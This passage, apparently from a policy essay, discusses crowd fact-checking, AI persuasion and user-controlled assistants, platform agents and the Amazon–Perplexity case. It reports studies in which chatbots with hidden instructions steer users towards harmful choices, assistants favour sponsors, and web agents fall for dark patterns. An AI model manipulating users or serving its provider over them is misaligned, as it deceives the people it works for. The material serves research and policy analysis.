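Suppose the general tendency is 0.5, ten equally lenient users all rate a note helpful, and their positions on the scale are fixed. If all ten are at +0.5, the system attributes most of their approval to their viewpoint and gives the note an appeal of about 0.22. Another thousand supporters at the same position would leave it at 0.22. But if five are at +0.5 and five at −0.5, viewpoint cannot explain why they agree, and the note's appeal is about 0.49. The full system has further checks, but this is why a large group with one viewpoint cannot get a note published just by having more supporters.

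The method therefore needs people who form their own judgements. It infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so it cannot detect whether a single rating is sincere. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated accounts can sometimes create a false appearance of agreement, and X has added defences against this. Even without deliberate deception, ten people who copied their ratings from the same AI system would provide less evidence than ten who had checked the note themselves.

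### How well Community Notes works

Twitter's early trials compared bridging with a simpler rule that selected notes if at least 84 per cent of ratings were favourable. In a survey in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by bridging made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22 per cent for the simpler rule. Republicans' ratings of how helpful the notes were rose by about ten percentage points, and Democrats' by about three. In a second survey in April 2022, notes chosen by bridging made people only 26 per cent less likely to agree. The first figure may have been too high because Twitter used that survey to choose the algorithm.

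The crowd does less well when compared with a central body of experts. *Trust the crowd* found crowdsourced fact-checking only as effective as expert fact-checking at reducing confidence in misinformation. The crowd also depends on the experts, since volunteers often cite professional fact-checkers, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). But its work can be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on Covid and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. Published notes also seem to slow the spread of the posts they correct. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that posts received 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note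 appeared, as well as fewer likes, replies and views.

Many notes arrive too late to make much difference. A four-year review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), put the average delay before publication at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80 per cent of its audience. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reported a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) gives medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the first stage, depending on whether posts contain images or video, and 6.4 to 7.3 hours for the second. The samples differ, but people or machines seem to be writing notes faster, while raters still take about as long to agree. Some delay is unavoidable when a note needs agreement from people on different sides.

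Coverage is also poor. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings and found that X had published 10.85 per cent of them. Only 1,921 were in Greek, and half of those had fewer than 20 ratings. When the researchers adjusted for the smaller number of ratings, Greek notes did about as well as others, so the main problem was a shortage of raters.

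Andreou and Sirivianos also found that people disagree in more ways than the system can represent. The system's single scale mostly tracks left and right, but a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improves predictions of how people will rate notes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those that divided them least on the second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Adding the second scale would not by itself get these notes published under the current rule, but it would let designers decide whether agreement between left and right is enough when people who trust institutions and people who do not still disagree.

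### What one owner can copy

None of these gains in accuracy requires many owners. One company can train several different models and take a majority vote. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate their argument with a single hiring committee that has two posts to fill. Under their assumption about first choices, the committee does better to fill one post and draw up a new ranking the next day for the other than to take the second name on its original list.

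X's parent company already does something similar. Since September 2025, outside developers and the company itself have been able to run AI systems that write Community Notes. The company's own system, Community Writer, gets up to three drafts from each of two models and chooses each model's best. Other models check the drafts, and the system runs some checks five times. According to Miller and colleagues, who work for the company, this one system wrote 52 per cent of the notes that raters approved for publication in June 2026.

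The notes can also be good. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes written by a separate AI writer over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI's notes a higher share of favourable ratings, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Writing notes therefore gives little reason to prefer distributed control. An owner with many models may even do better than separate developers, because it can select models that make different mistakes. Its main difficulty is that models built from similar data may make the same mistakes, but it can license models from other companies.

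**Independent people are harder to copy.** The Community Writer includes models trained on past ratings to predict which notes people will find helpful. Yet in each of its four main streams of posts, raters approved a note on only about 8 to 10 per cent of the posts for which it submitted one. This is an imperfect test of its predictions, since some notes received too few ratings. But a simulation of past raters cannot consult a source that nobody has seen before, or find out what happened at a local meeting. People who distrust a company also have little reason to accept its claim that a model of them would have agreed.

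X gets independent judgement another way, by leaving the decision to volunteers while keeping ownership of the system. This gives X much of the benefit of distributed control, but X can take the decision back. Outsiders can check the results because X publishes its code and ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos could reproduce almost perfectly which notes were published and which were rejected. But those checks also depend on X. The data Andreou and Sirivianos downloaded in June 2026 contained about 213 million usable ratings. By 5 July the public release had shrunk to about 56 million, and they could no longer obtain the June file.

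**Some people will not hand over their data.** A trade union might share its members' complaints with a system it controls but refuse to give them to an employer. An employer with an equally good model could still do worse because it would lack this information. Acemoglu and colleagues do not model refusal, but in their terms, the local system could learn from the informed group and the global one could not. This advantage lasts only while people can refuse. The global system's owner may be able to buy the data, require it as a condition of using a service, or infer it from other records.

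**Freedom to dissent matters most when the owner has a stake in the answer.** Suppose a company runs three models that are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. In one case in ten, the company wants a particular wrong answer and makes all three give it. The majority is right only 70.6 per cent of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 90 per cent. If each model has a separate owner and only one owner interferes, the other two models can still outvote the third when both are right. The majority is then right about 75.5 per cent of the time, as long as the interfering owner cannot buy, threaten or replace the others.

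## Personal assistants that guard users against manipulation

An assistant that detects manipulation is probably the best-known example of a tool that people might want to control themselves. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. It can come from a scammer, a political campaign or the app a person is using. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) draws on messages that real companion apps use to press users to stay after they say goodbye. Some of these messages play on the fear of missing out.

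### How persuasive AI has become

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people without telling them whether their partner was human.

In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Talking to the AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than chatting about a neutral topic did. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their effect still rose to only 9.7 points. In the fourth experiment, people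 could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

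Persuasion of this kind is not always manipulation. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people with information, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. When the team contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation may do little lasting harm, but the experiments do not show what happens when someone talks to the same persuasive system every day.

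The result about speed suggests that an assistant could protect users without judging whether a message is manipulative. It could shorten a persuader's messages or delay each one by a minute and a half. The protection would be limited, since the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. The researchers also slowed the AI itself, so they did not test a filter on the user's side.

### What the assistant would do

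The most detailed sketch is the "guardian angel" in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note that the organisation calls rough. The software would run on top of a person's email, chat, documents and phone. It would have access to what the user has just typed, who will receive it, and the user's calendar and earlier commitments. Where possible, this information would stay on the user's device. Some of its classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) would check for financial, legal, privacy and other risks, and others for signs that the user is too tired, hurried or upset to decide well.

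Depending on how serious the problem seemed, the assistant might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. It might also alert someone the user trusts, if the user had agreed to this. It would offer alternatives such as waiting or getting a second opinion, but nothing in the sketch stops the user from going ahead.

To know what counts as a mistake, the assistant needs some idea of the user's considered aims. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposes that it should ideally learn them from revealed preferences, meaning what the user's choices show, and ask the user when necessary. But those choices include ones made under pressure, so someone who keeps giving in to pushy sellers would look like someone who enjoys shopping. Forethought wants the assistant to aim for what the user will endorse later. For a related tool that would choose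 what appears in a person's news feed, it suggests asking the person a few days later whether the content was worthwhile, with an occasional longer interview. That helps with regretted purchases, but someone whose beliefs have been changed by manipulation may still approve of the result.

Suppose a scammer calls a woman whose assistant is transcribing the call. He gives his name and says he works in her bank's fraud department. Real banks make such calls, so the assistant might show a small cue at most. The caller then says that someone is emptying her account right now and that she must not hang up or speak to anyone else. Urgency and isolation together are more suspicious, so the assistant might display a message asking whether she could ring the bank back herself.

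The caller asks her to move £4,000 to a "safe account". This matches a common fraud, so the assistant gives an explicit warning, kept very short because she is listening to him and cannot read a page. She opens her banking app anyway. The assistant suggests waiting ten minutes and displays the number printed on her bank card. It also messages her sister, an option she chose months ago, but she can still send the money.

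An earlier warning would give the caller less time to win her confidence, but it would be based on less evidence. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes this trade-off between speed and accuracy in its review of scam detectors that use language models. These detectors have also tended to miss many scams, and scammers may be able to evade them by rewording their messages. An assistant that can catch the scammer also reduces her privacy, because it has to process calls from her doctor and her friends too.

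A bank or phone company could do much of this work, and might do it better because it handles millions of payments or calls. A phone company, for example, could see that the same number had rung 5,000 customers that morning. Email providers already block a lot of spam by pooling users' reports, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that personal assistants could share information in a similar way. A bank also usually wants to prevent the fraud. Scam calls are therefore a fairly weak argument for putting the user in control. The argument is much stronger when the persuader is the company that supplies the assistant, or somebody who pays that company.

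### What loyalty would require

Aguirre and colleagues start with the duties that doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain and puts the user's interests first. Users or auditors should be able to see the system's goals. The system should also explain its decisions in a way that teaches the user something, track where data came from and who has rights to them, and protect the user's privacy.

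In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes that people keep their personal data in a store separate from any AI system. Many sources could add to the store, and many AI systems could read from it. An outsider, such as a bank considering a loan, could verify that the data are accurate. Users would decide who may see which data and could check later who had looked. The store would have to resist both tampering and theft, and be usable by ordinary people. Schneier develops this kind of technology at the company Inrupt, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

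A separate store could make it easier to leave a disloyal assistant, because users would keep their history. Schneier also argues that an AI system cannot easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it uses. This seems too hopeful, because an assistant could use accurate data about a traveller's tastes to sell her the hotel that pays the highest commission. A guardian assistant would need to meet both Schneier's requirements, on who holds the information, and those of Aguirre and colleagues, on whose interests it serves.

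Complete loyalty to one person could also harm others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised the same evening to his wife and to a secretary-general who is flying in to see him. To resolve the conflict, his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They reply that an assistant should learn how much its user cares about other people, within some fixed ethical limits. They admit that this would not stop a malicious user from using a powerful assistant to do harm.

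### Trials of protection

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings during a conversation. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as riskier financial decisions. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to say that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a tag to see the phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The DISARM group's beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no disclosures.

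The effect is large, but DISARM did not have to detect manipulation, because the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that had only the text, it hardly agreed with human judges, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human judges scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what manipulation looks like.

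The trial also cannot separate the effect of the tags from that of the general warning that came first. A general warning may offer some protection by itself. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warning people before they started talking to a persuasive AI helped protect them. Such a warning needs no detector, but it cannot identify which parts of a conversation to distrust.

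A smaller trial, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), did use a detector that worked from the text. In it, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to steer them at ten points, for instance by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. People with no protection followed 71.7 per cent of these suggestions, compared with 53.7 per cent for people who saw a cartoon dog bark and show a warning they could dismiss. People who had to write a reply to the warning before continuing followed 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from the rate with no protection or with the dismissible warning. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help.

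This comes closer to the proposed assistant, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 150 people in five groups. The detector also had an easier task than it would have in ordinary life, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave it definitions of the same five kinds of manipulation that they had instructed the chatbot to use. Two people who checked a sample of the messages agreed about 91 per cent of them. A persuader who knew the five definitions could try a different kind of manipulation.

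Software can also protect social media users by changing what they see instead of warning them about it. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For some users, the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes much further down the feed, while for others it moved extra posts of this kind up. It did this for seven days without any help from X.

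People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with an unchanged feed. People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler than their own comparison group. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of change in American attitudes, although the warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 degrees. The experiment shows that an outside tool can change a feed and affect how its users feel. But the researchers chose the ranking, and about three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience. A tool like this protects its users only if they, or someone they have good reason to trust, decide which posts it moves up or down.

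*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) reports that several language models were good at detecting scams as a phone call progressed. Despite its title, the paper did not measure how warnings affect people and left that for a later study.

None of these trials tests the full proposal. A full test would require an assistant that learns one person's aims, works across email, phone and web for months, and faces persuaders who know about it and try to get round it.

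### When manipulation works on the assistant

Many future assistants will act for their users as well as advise them, and manipulation may then target the assistants themselves. Websites already use dark patterns, which are designs that trick visitors into doing what the owner wants. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that adds an extra service to a customer's basket, hoping the customer will pay for it without noticing.

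*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested dark patterns on AI agents in 700 web tasks, 600 on artificial websites and 100 from real ones. On the artificial websites, the dark patterns worked between 60 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 31 per cent for human volunteers. On the real websites, the rates were 55 to 71 per cent for agents and 33 per cent for people. The agents were able to do the tasks, since every agent succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial websites.

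More capable models were not better at resisting dark patterns. In one family of models, the patterns worked 38.5 per cent of the time on the smallest version and 73.7 per cent on the largest. Part of this rise may be because the smallest version failed most tasks and may often have stopped before it reached the dark pattern. But giving another model more time to reason also made it more susceptible. For example, it closed a pop-up for an air fryer that was "soon gone forever" whether it had little time or more. With little time it chose a different air fryer, but with more time it later treated the pop-up as a clue that the product must be good. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

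Instructions that warned the agents about dark patterns reduced the patterns' effectiveness by 12 per cent on average. A separate model that looked for dark patterns and flagged them reduced their effectiveness by 28.6 per cent. This gives some support to having one system act and another check for manipulation.

Leaving the decision to the user may help more, because people and agents fall for different things. Claims that many other customers were buying a product worked on people in 18 per cent of tasks and on agents in 60 to 94 per cent. With hidden extras, people did about as badly as the best agent. A dark pattern that works on 70 per cent of agents and 31 per cent of people would succeed about 22 per cent of the time if it had to get past both and their mistakes were independent. But their mistakes will not be independent if people approve whatever their assistant suggests.

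### False alarms and dependence

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when real manipulation is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one phone call in 1,000 is a scam, and an assistant flags 90 per cent of scams and 1 per cent of honest calls. Only about 8 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If it waits until a caller asks for money, and one in 20 of those calls is a scam, about 83 per cent will be correct. This is a reason to match the response to the severity and context of the problem, as Forethought suggests, because a mistaken visual cue does the user much less harm than a mistaken explicit warning.

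People get used to repeated warnings and stop reading them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite evidence that a faulty monitor can lead people away from accurate information. Everyone in the DISARM trial talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial cannot show how many people would have rejected good advice from an honest one because of a mistaken tag.

Mistaken warnings could also affect politics. If millions of people used the same assistant and it flagged one party's emotional appeals more readily than another's, whoever set its standards would gain influence over public debate. Users could reduce this risk by choosing between assistants with different standards, but most people keep the default settings.

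Dependence is harder to judge because the trials were so short. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that relying on assistants may make people less capable, and they propose that assistants explain their reasons and encourage people to reflect. The barking dog did not obviously teach anyone to recognise manipulation. The typical participant in every group flagged none of the manipulative messages, and those who saw the successful warnings did no better than the others. The warnings changed what people chose, but that benefit might well disappear when the assistant is switched off. That may be acceptable, as it is with spam filters, provided the assistant is reliably available and honest.

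### When the assistant serves its provider

To guard a user against manipulation, an assistant must know when the user is tired, what frightens them and which arguments work on them. A disloyal provider could use the same knowledge to manipulate the user. Forethought uses the term "fallen angels" for harmful tools like this that closely resemble its own designs.

Advertising is the most familiar reason an assistant might be disloyal to its user. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested five leading AI models on 2,012 people who were choosing products. The chatbots could steer people towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing, and labels like those that online shops already use did not seem to make the steering clear. Default choices can have a similar effect without any advertisement, for example when an assistant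 always books through its provider's own travel service and never mentions a competitor.

Aguirre and colleagues did not expect disclosure to solve the problem, because companies would hide the declarations in terms of service that nobody reads, or show so many that people would dismiss them, as they do with cookie notices. They proposed that providers earn money from people using the assistant rather than from what it recommends. For example, Apple could include a loyal assistant in the price of a phone, or a company could charge a subscription.

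Payment of this kind would remove the reason to favour a particular hotel, but not every conflict of interest. A company that earns money from continued use has a reason to keep people using its product, which can lead it to discourage them from leaving, as some companion apps do. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that subscriptions may also give richer people more loyal assistants than poorer people get. They doubt that consumer demand alone will change the industry, because people have often preferred speed, convenience and a low price to privacy and transparency.

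Neither business model deals with a provider that wants influence for its own sake. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the most persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. An assistant that warned about every campaign except the one its provider supported would have a similar effect.

### Whether outsiders can check

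Users will struggle to detect any of this, because successful manipulation feels like ordinary advice. Aguirre and colleagues propose letting auditors examine a system's goals. Publishing the instructions a provider gives its model would help but would not be enough because, as Smith and colleagues note, training can also give a model a tendency to steer people.

Auditors could test an assistant's behaviour by sending it many ordinary requests and comparing its recommendations with independent ratings and prices. If a provider slants one answer in 100, a random sample of 300 requests has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one slanted answer. If it slants one in 10,000, the auditors need about 30,000 requests for the same chance. They also have to recognise the slanted answer. A single bad hotel recommendation may be an honest mistake, so they need enough cases to see who benefits.

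Tests of this kind could expose a steady preference for sponsors, but they would be much less likely to catch a provider that slanted answers only for undecided voters in the week before an election, or one that changed the model after the audit. Running the assistant on the user's own device could at least prevent changes without the user's consent. An independent monitor could also check the assistant during real conversations, although people would then have to trust the monitor.

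The law could make the auditors' task easier by forbidding the most obvious conflicts of interest. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish a system that gives worse advice because its maker receives a kickback from one that merely fails to work out what its user wants. A court would struggle to decide whether an assistant had served somebody's "best interest", but an auditor can look for payments in a company's accounts. Auditors would find no evidence there, however, if an owner slanted the assistant's political advice without being paid to.

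## Personal assistants in dealings with firms and platforms

Even a loyal assistant has to deal with companies whose interests differ from its user's. It might claim a refund, compare prices or negotiate a phone contract, and each task can affect the user's bargaining power differently.

Complaining to a firm mostly takes patience. Suppose an airline owes every delayed passenger £20, but the claim form takes an hour, so only one passenger in ten completes it. The airline pays an average of £2 per delayed passenger. If assistants completed the form for everyone, the average would rise to £20, and preventing delays might become cheaper than paying the claims. The airline could respond by requiring a phone call from a human.

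An assistant that compares prices can give its user a better alternative if negotiations fail. Suppose a traveller would pay up to £100 for a hotel room that costs the hotel £60 to provide. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over the £40 difference. If the hotel has the better negotiator and wins three-quarters of this, the price is £90. But if the traveller's assistant finds an equally good room nearby for £75, the hotel has to match that price however well it negotiates. She may therefore gain more from an assistant that searches widely than from one that haggles well. Whoever controls the search also has a lot of influence over the price, and online that is often a platform.

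### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that platforms get their power from being intermediaries. Intermediaries differ in whether they represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between the parties, in whether they serve their clients or themselves, and in how far they determine what the parties can do. Kapoor and colleagues describe a platform as a go-between that serves itself and sets the terms. For example, eBay detects and forbids attempts by its users to exchange contact details. Platforms also track their users, decide what they see, and write and enforce the rules they must follow.

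A platform agent is an AI agent that a platform company supplies and controls. Kapoor and colleagues include agents from companies that hope to become platforms, such as OpenAI. They expect these agents to extend the power that platforms already have. At present, an Airbnb guest can arrange a second visit directly with the owner, and a shopper can read about a product elsewhere before buying it. People who leave all this to a platform's agent have fewer chances to notice that it favours the platform's own products or those of its advertisers. The agent would also collect information about its user over many years, and anyone who left would have to start again with an agent without that information. The company could also build its rules into the agent, so that it would not carry out requests that broke them.

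Kapoor and colleagues think this will happen by default. Platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI models, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Many people may also find a platform's agent more convenient.

Their alternative is the agent advocate, which represents only its user and runs on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could browse a platform and bring back the useful parts without the tracking or advertisements. It could also combine several social media feeds, or run one group chat for friends who use different messaging services. This would weaken network effects, the pull of a service that everyone else already uses. Buyers and sellers who each had an advocate would still need some service to match them, but their advocates could watch it for unfair treatment and switch to a better one.

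Kapoor and colleagues ask for three kinds of intervention:

- **Public access to computing power and independent models.** A platform company can license its model on terms that forbid using it to draw revenue away from the platform, so they want governments to fund public alternatives.
- **Open interoperability and safety standards.** Credentials would show what an agent can do and who is accountable for it, shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate, and clearing houses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.
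- **Market regulation.** Regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents and make sure that users can take their data to another provider.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that earlier attempts to decentralise digital technology often failed. A company that started by building advocates could also turn to platform agents later, for the same profits. Yet they call agent advocates, with suitable safeguards, a Pareto improvement on the default, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. This claim is too strong, because platforms would lose advertising revenue and users might lose the free services it pays for.

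They also doubt that clearing houses would become the new platforms, because each would do only one job. But if every agent needed a clearing house to trade, whoever ran it would still have the power to exclude people.

### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Each of the 69 volunteers had a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting the volunteers.

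Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the volunteers exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

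People did worse when the weaker model, Haiku, represented them. They completed about two fewer deals than people represented by Opus, a large difference given that the average in the real market was 5.4 per person. In the mixed markets, 44 items sold once through each model, and they sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

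Anthropic also used all 782 sales to estimate the effect of having Opus on each side of a deal. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. Adding the two estimates gives a price for each pairing of buyer and seller.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Estimated price compared with Haiku on both sides |
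|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | No difference |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

Giving both sides the better model hardly changes the price, so the advantage comes from having a better model than the other side. The estimates may exaggerate this advantage, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones. Anthropic says its results resemble those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who studied how a model's size affects its ability to negotiate.

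Most people with the weaker model do not seem to have noticed. On average, people rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both parties. A second comparison is less informative because the sample is small. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance, but it does not rule out a real preference. If 60 per cent of people in general preferred Opus's results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant majority only about 15 per cent of the time.

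The volunteers at least saw the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer sees one price and cannot tell what a better agent would have paid.

Instructions did little to make up for a weaker model. People who told their agents to negotiate aggressively did not pay less when buying, and they sold for more mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results.

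The volunteers were colleagues trading mostly cheap goods, and Anthropic had not set up the market to be especially competitive. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has some interest in showing that the better one is worth having. The experiment is still fairly good evidence on this question, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the volunteers traded their own belongings.

### Why an agent for everyone is not enough

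Companies are likely to have better agents than their customers. Suppose a better model would gain a phone company £2 a year from each of its million customers. The company could spend up to £2 million a year on it, while a customer with one contract would gain only £2 from an equally good model. The company can also learn from a million negotiations, whereas a customer may negotiate only once a year.

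A provider of assistants could close much of this gap, because it would also take part in millions of negotiations. But it would then be a large company that knew how much millions of people were willing to pay, and its users would again depend on its loyalty.

The gap is most dangerous where prices are negotiable or secret, as with insurance renewals and salaries. It matters less when a shop charges everyone the same advertised price, because a better negotiator can gain little, or when the task is completing a claim form, which almost any competent assistant can do.

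An assistant also has to keep secret the most its user will pay. If the hotel learned that the traveller would pay £100, it could hold out for nearly that much. In Project Deal, one agent running on Opus advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. Anthropic warns that people may trick agents into revealing information, and that companies may design their offers to catch an agent's attention, as they already do with human shoppers. Skill in haggling may not help much against these tactics. In the DECEPTICON tests of dark patterns, the largest model in one family was more susceptible than the smallest.

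*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, includes agents for both customers and businesses, whereas Project Deal had no companies on the other side of the bargain. It covers a purchase from search through enquiries and possible negotiation to the transaction. Because the customers and businesses are artificial, researchers can specify what each purchase is worth, then measure how much customers gain and how vulnerable their agents are to manipulation. Other researchers can use the simulation to test different market designs, but it cannot show whether real customers would notice a bad deal.

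### Whether a platform must let the agent in

An assistant can compare prices only at shops whose sites it can access. A platform may prefer its own assistant, and Amazon now has one in its search bar. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that the assistant appears there by default, whereas customers had to click an icon to use its predecessor. Amazon has also blocked programs from other companies. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had blocked the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, after earlier blocking the one that collects training data.

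Amazon's dispute with the AI start-up Perplexity shows how far American law protects a user's agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and in November 2025 sued under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. In March 2026 a judge temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the ban while it considered the case and overturned it on 4 August.

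The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, therefore concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. He added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

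Technical design made a direct difference here, because the court relied on the fact that the browser runs on the user's machine. Judge Smith left open whether a company with more control over its assistant might itself count as entering the site. An assistant that runs entirely on its provider's servers might therefore get less protection.

The ruling covered only the hacking laws and did not give users a right to use an assistant on Amazon's site. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

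Amazon then turned to contract law. In September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That month it also blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and told users that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have agreed to. Perplexity asked a federal judge to dismiss the amended suit. By 1 December the judge had cut parts of it but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

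Some of Amazon's objections to outside agents are reasonable. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop has good reason to want to know whether an order comes from a person or from a program that may have misunderstood one.

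An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Comet did not send the usual signal that its assistant was active, and Judge Smith treated this decision as central to the dispute because the signal would have let Amazon block the assistant. The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose would make agents safer to deal with, but without a rule limiting a platform's reasons for refusal, they would also make it easier for the platform to exclude every agent except its own.

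An agent from outside the platform doesn't necessarily serve the user's interests either. Meta is itself a platform company. Some users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company in November, alleging that the browser kept recording which sites they visited after they had turned this off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

### What the European Union has ordered

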